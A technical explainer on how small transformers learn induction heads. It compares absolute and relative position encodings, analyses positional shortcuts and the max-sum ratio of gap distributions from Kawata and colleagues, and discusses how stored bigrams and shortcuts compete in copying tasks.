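A model can fail to copy when a pair appears at an unfamiliar position, even if every trigger and output is familiar. The first-layer head may not have learned to attend to the previous token at that position, or the model may have learned to copy from the answer's usual position instead of from the token after the trigger. Stored bigrams don't cause either failure, but the model may use them to predict the next token once copying fails.

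### Absolute and relative positions

With absolute positions, W_K^1 needs a separate association for each position. In the three-step theorem of 2023, its strength is roughly proportional to

P(t_q = t − 1) / t,

where t_q is the position of the first trigger. The factor 1/t comes from the softmax. Before training, the head at position t gives each of the t tokens it can see a weight of 1/t, and a small increase in one token's score raises that weight by only (1/t)(1 − 1/t) times the increase. If the first trigger is equally likely to be anywhere, the association at position 200 is about a tenth as strong as the one at position 20.

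The probability in the numerator matters far more for a common trigger. If a character makes up 5% of the text, its first occurrence is about 10,000 times less likely to be at position 199 than at position 19, so late positions get almost no training signal from first occurrences.

In the relative design of Wang and Sato, W_K^1 instead stores one association per token, which connects that token with r_{−1}, the vector for one step back. They prove that under the same three-step training, its strength is roughly proportional to

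Σ_t P(t_q = t − 1) / t.

Each position now contributes to the same association, so what the model learns at position 20 also works at position 200.

Both versions were trained on sequences of 256 tokens. The memory recall probe on W_K^1 showed that the relative version had stored over 90% of the intended associations. The absolute version lacked most of the associations for positions after 128, although half of every training sequence lay beyond that point.

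This gap causes errors when a trigger first occurs late. The model then never marks the output as "preceded by the trigger", so the second layer has nothing to match. Such a sequence is fairly ordinary for rare triggers, though Wang and Sato call it contrived. If positions are roughly independent, a character that makes up 1% of the text is missing from the first 128 tokens in about 28% of sequences, compared with about 0.1% for a character that makes up 5%.

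### Training on 128 tokens and testing on 256

Wang and Sato also trained both versions on sequences of 128 tokens and tested them on sequences twice as long:

| | First 128 positions | All 256 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, absolute positions | 0.828 | 0.793 |
| Accuracy, relative positions | 0.873 | 0.897 |
| Attention score, absolute positions | 0.546 | 0.198 |
| Attention score, relative positions | 0.951 | 0.934 |

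The absolute version has no trained associations for positions 129 to 256, so some decline was inevitable. But its first-layer head already worked poorly from about position 100, within the training length, which is consistent with the weakening that the theorem predicts. The longer sequences also contain distances that the relative version did not see in training. W_K^1 has no strong association for these distances, so positions at those distances mostly get scores near zero, which barely affect a sharp softmax.

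The absolute version's attention score fell by almost two-thirds, but its accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points, probably in part because the previous-token head has to mark each output only once. If "x" follows "e" at position 30, an "e" at position 230 can still use that mark, even if the head has failed everywhere since position 100. Only triggers that first occur late have no marked output to use. Average accuracy may therefore drop just slightly even when the previous-token head has stopped working over half the sequence.

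The relative version's accuracy rose on the longer sequences, probably because later triggers have more earlier examples to copy from.

### Why relative positions can fail on new tokens

With relative positions, the previous-token head fails at tokens that were not in the training data, as Wang and Sato remark, because W_K^1 links only tokens seen in training with r_{−1}. A version that uses absolute positions still works at unseen tokens.

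The remark applies even more to new outputs than to new triggers, because the search starts from the output's position. The W_K^1 that Wang and Sato construct sums only over possible triggers, which is enough only if every output can also be a trigger.

The relative scheme removes the weakness at late positions, but it may have a milder one at tokens that are rarely outputs. In the proof, the association for a token v grows mainly from sequences in which v is the output. The proof assumes that all tokens are equally frequent, so all the associations are equally strong. If some tokens are rarely outputs, their associations should be weaker, and the first layer should find the previous token less reliably at those tokens.

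For a new token, the result also depends on chance. In 128 dimensions, its random overlap with each known embedding is about 0.088 in size. Across 65 known tokens, these overlaps add up to a score of about √65 × 0.088, or 0.7 in size, compared with an intended score of 1 for a known token. The sign is random, so the score would increase attention to the previous position for some new tokens and reduce it for others.

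Some relative schemes don't have this weakness. The language model T5, for example, learns a number for each range of distances and adds it to the attention score, whatever the tokens are. A previous-token head built on such a number would also work for new tokens.

### A shortcut based on position

Even when a model can find the previous token at every position, it may learn something other than copying by content. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata et al., December 2025) introduces a task in which position alone is enough to find the answer.

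Each sequence starts with ℓ_1 filler tokens, followed by a trigger and its output, ℓ_2 more filler tokens and the trigger again. The model has to predict the output. During training, ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 have the same value ℓ, the gap, which can vary between sequences. With "e" as the trigger, "x" as the output and a gap of 3, a training sequence is

h p r e x m d n e.

The final trigger is at position 9 and the output at position 5. In general, the final trigger is at T = 2ℓ + 3 and the output at (T + 1)/2. A model can get every training sequence right by reading the token at that middle position, without checking what came before it. Moving the first trigger breaks the rule:

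h e x p r m d n e.

The right answer is still "x", but position 5 now holds "r".

The filler tokens and outputs come from the same uniform distribution, and triggers appear only in their two fixed roles. All outputs are equally common after each trigger, so a stored bigram can't explain a preference for "r".

The model has one attention layer and no separate feed-forward layer. Its input at each position contains the position, the current token and the previous token in separate blocks, so it does not need to learn a previous-token head. Training takes one gradient step on the value matrix, which maps the attended input to logits, and then one on the matrix that computes the attention scores.

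After training with one trigger and one gap, the second matrix contains two useful kinds of association. One links the current trigger to any position whose previous token is that trigger, as an induction head requires. The other links position T to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3. Both positions help predict the output token because it is at ℓ + 2 and the input at ℓ + 3 contains it as the previous token.

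In the shifted sequence, the induction association leads to position 3, which holds "x". The positional association leads to positions 5 and 6, which both support "r". All three positions get about the same score in this simplified picture, so "r" gets about twice as much support as "x" and the model answers "r".

### How varied the gaps must be

Varying the gap weakens the positional associations because each gap requires a different one. A gap of 3 connects position 9 with position 5, and a gap of 8 connects position 19 with position 10. The induction association is the same for every gap, so all sequences help train it.

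Kawata and colleagues measure the balance with the *max-sum ratio*. If q_ℓ is the probability of gap ℓ, the ratio is

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ).

The numerator represents the strongest positional association, and the denominator represents the induction association. The division by ℓ arises for the same reason as the factor 1/t above. Attention starts out uniform, so a single position in a long sequence has a small weight and produces a small gradient.

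With only one gap, R is 1. If the gaps 1 to 10 are equally likely,

R = 1 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) = 0.34.

For the gaps 10 to 19, it is

R = (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19) = 0.14.

Both ranges contain ten gaps, but in the first, the shortest gap contributes a third of the total by itself. (The proofs assume gaps of at least 4, so the first range only illustrates the formula. The gaps 4 to 13 give 0.19.)

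Making the gaps longer is thus much more effective than adding more of them. A range that starts at 1 would have to extend to about 740 to reach 0.14. However, longer sequences need more computation, and the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues calculate which distribution needs the least computation while keeping R at or below 1/N_trg, where N_trg is the number of possible triggers. It uses only the gaps from 1 to N_trg and makes each gap's probability proportional to its length. With ten triggers, a gap of 10 would be ten times as common as a gap of 1.

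Longer training sequences can also help for a different reason, even in models that have no position vectors to memorise. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies how well such models handle strings longer than those in training. Some differences between two models appear only on sufficiently long strings, so short ones can't show which model is right. In the paper's bound, the number of training strings needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/a, where a is the probability that a random string of the training length is informative. With an alphabet of two letters and a critical length of 10, a is 1/1,024 for strings of length 10 and about 0.98 for strings of length 30. Tripling the length therefore reduces the required number of strings about a thousandfold, but increasing it further hardly helps. The result is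 about learning from strings in general and doesn't specifically cover triggers or stored bigrams.

### Why more triggers make it harder

For unlimited data, Kawata and colleagues prove two thresholds for R, both of order 1/N_trg. The trained model predicts the right output for every combination of ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 that fits the maximum length if R is below the lower threshold, but fails on some combinations if R is above the upper one. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so we can't tell from R = 0.14 alone whether a model with, say, five triggers would succeed.

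The thresholds fall with the number of triggers because the induction head needs an association for each trigger. With N_trg equally likely triggers, each association is trained on only 1/N_trg of the sequences. A positional association works for all triggers and is trained on every sequence with the right gap. The ratio of positional to induction strength is therefore about R × N_trg. For gaps of 10 to 19, the ratio is 0.14 with one trigger and 0.97 with seven, so with seven triggers the two are about equally strong.

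Bietti and colleagues found that having *fewer* triggers can slow the learning of the induction head, but they varied the number of triggers per sequence, and more triggers per sequence mean more output tokens to learn from. Here each sequence has one trigger however many are possible, so a larger set only divides the same number of examples among more triggers.

With finite data, the same thresholds hold if the training set is large enough. When the number of triggers and the distribution of gaps are fixed, the required number of sequences grows as the fifth power of the vocabulary size, up to logarithmic factors. The theory also assumes that the sequence length is much smaller than the vocabulary size. As with the 2023 theorem, small experiments don't meet these conditions, so they test whether the mechanism also holds outside them.

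### Experiments with moved triggers

In one experiment, Kawata and colleagues used 16 tokens, two of them triggers. When the training gap was always 3, the attention matrix had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a comparatively weak induction association. When the gaps ranged from 3 to 8, the positional links were weaker and the induction association dominated.

They then trained one-layer models on 8,192 sequences for every range of gaps between 3 and 15. Each of the 1,024 test sequences had a length seen in training, but its first trigger was at a new position. The shortcut therefore gave a definite answer, which was usually wrong. Accuracy tended to rise as the longest training gap increased. With more possible triggers, the models needed longer gaps to succeed, as the theory predicts.

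The errors also followed the predicted pattern. Models trained on narrow ranges often gave the token at the middle position. Others gave the token at the earliest position where an output had appeared in training, regardless of where the final trigger was. This second error comes from associations between the trigger token and the usual output positions. These associations are strongest for the shortest gap and weaken as the number of triggers grows, because each trigger has its own. Both errors became less common as the longest gap increased.

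A three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, trained with AdamW on all its weights at once, showed the same change from shortcut to copying, but less abruptly. This is the better evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the two artificial gradient steps. The experiment used only one trigger, so it doesn't test how the threshold depends on the number of triggers.

Kawata and colleagues leave relative positions to future work. With a single gap, a model could presumably learn to look ℓ + 1 tokens back. With several gaps, the distance alone doesn't identify the output, and the model can't calculate the middle of the sequence unless it has some other way to tell how long the sequence is.

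### Positional shortcuts and stored bigrams as competitors

Stored bigrams and positional shortcuts both help a model during training when the data are too regular, but they depend on different regularities. A stored bigram helps when the trigger predicts the output, and a positional shortcut helps when the current position predicts where the output is. Drawing outputs uniformly removes the advantage of a stored bigram but not that of a positional shortcut. In Kawata and colleagues' task, the outputs were uniform from the start, and models trained with too little variety in the gaps still failed. In the 2023 task, triggers occurred at irregular positions, yet training on bigram outputs still lowered accuracy on uniform ones.

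A stored bigram adds to the logit of a competing token after the induction head has copied the right one. A positional shortcut interferes earlier, by drawing attention to the wrong position so that the head copies less of the right token. Wang and Sato's logit formula can't represent the shortcut's effect, because it assumes that attention goes only to positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the trigger. Deleting the feed-forward layer wouldn't correct the error. Measured attention to the right token would be low whether the trigger's association is missing or is present but outweighed by a positional one.

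Moving the first trigger-output pair while keeping the final trigger in place would help distinguish a model that follows a stored bigram from one that uses the middle position. The first should keep predicting the trigger's usual successor, while the second should predict whatever token is now in the middle position.

Changing both the trigger and its position would confound the test. If the gaps stay equal and only the trigger is new, the positional shortcut still finds the output, but an induction head without an association for that trigger fails. High accuracy on new triggers is therefore not evidence of copying by content unless their positions also vary.
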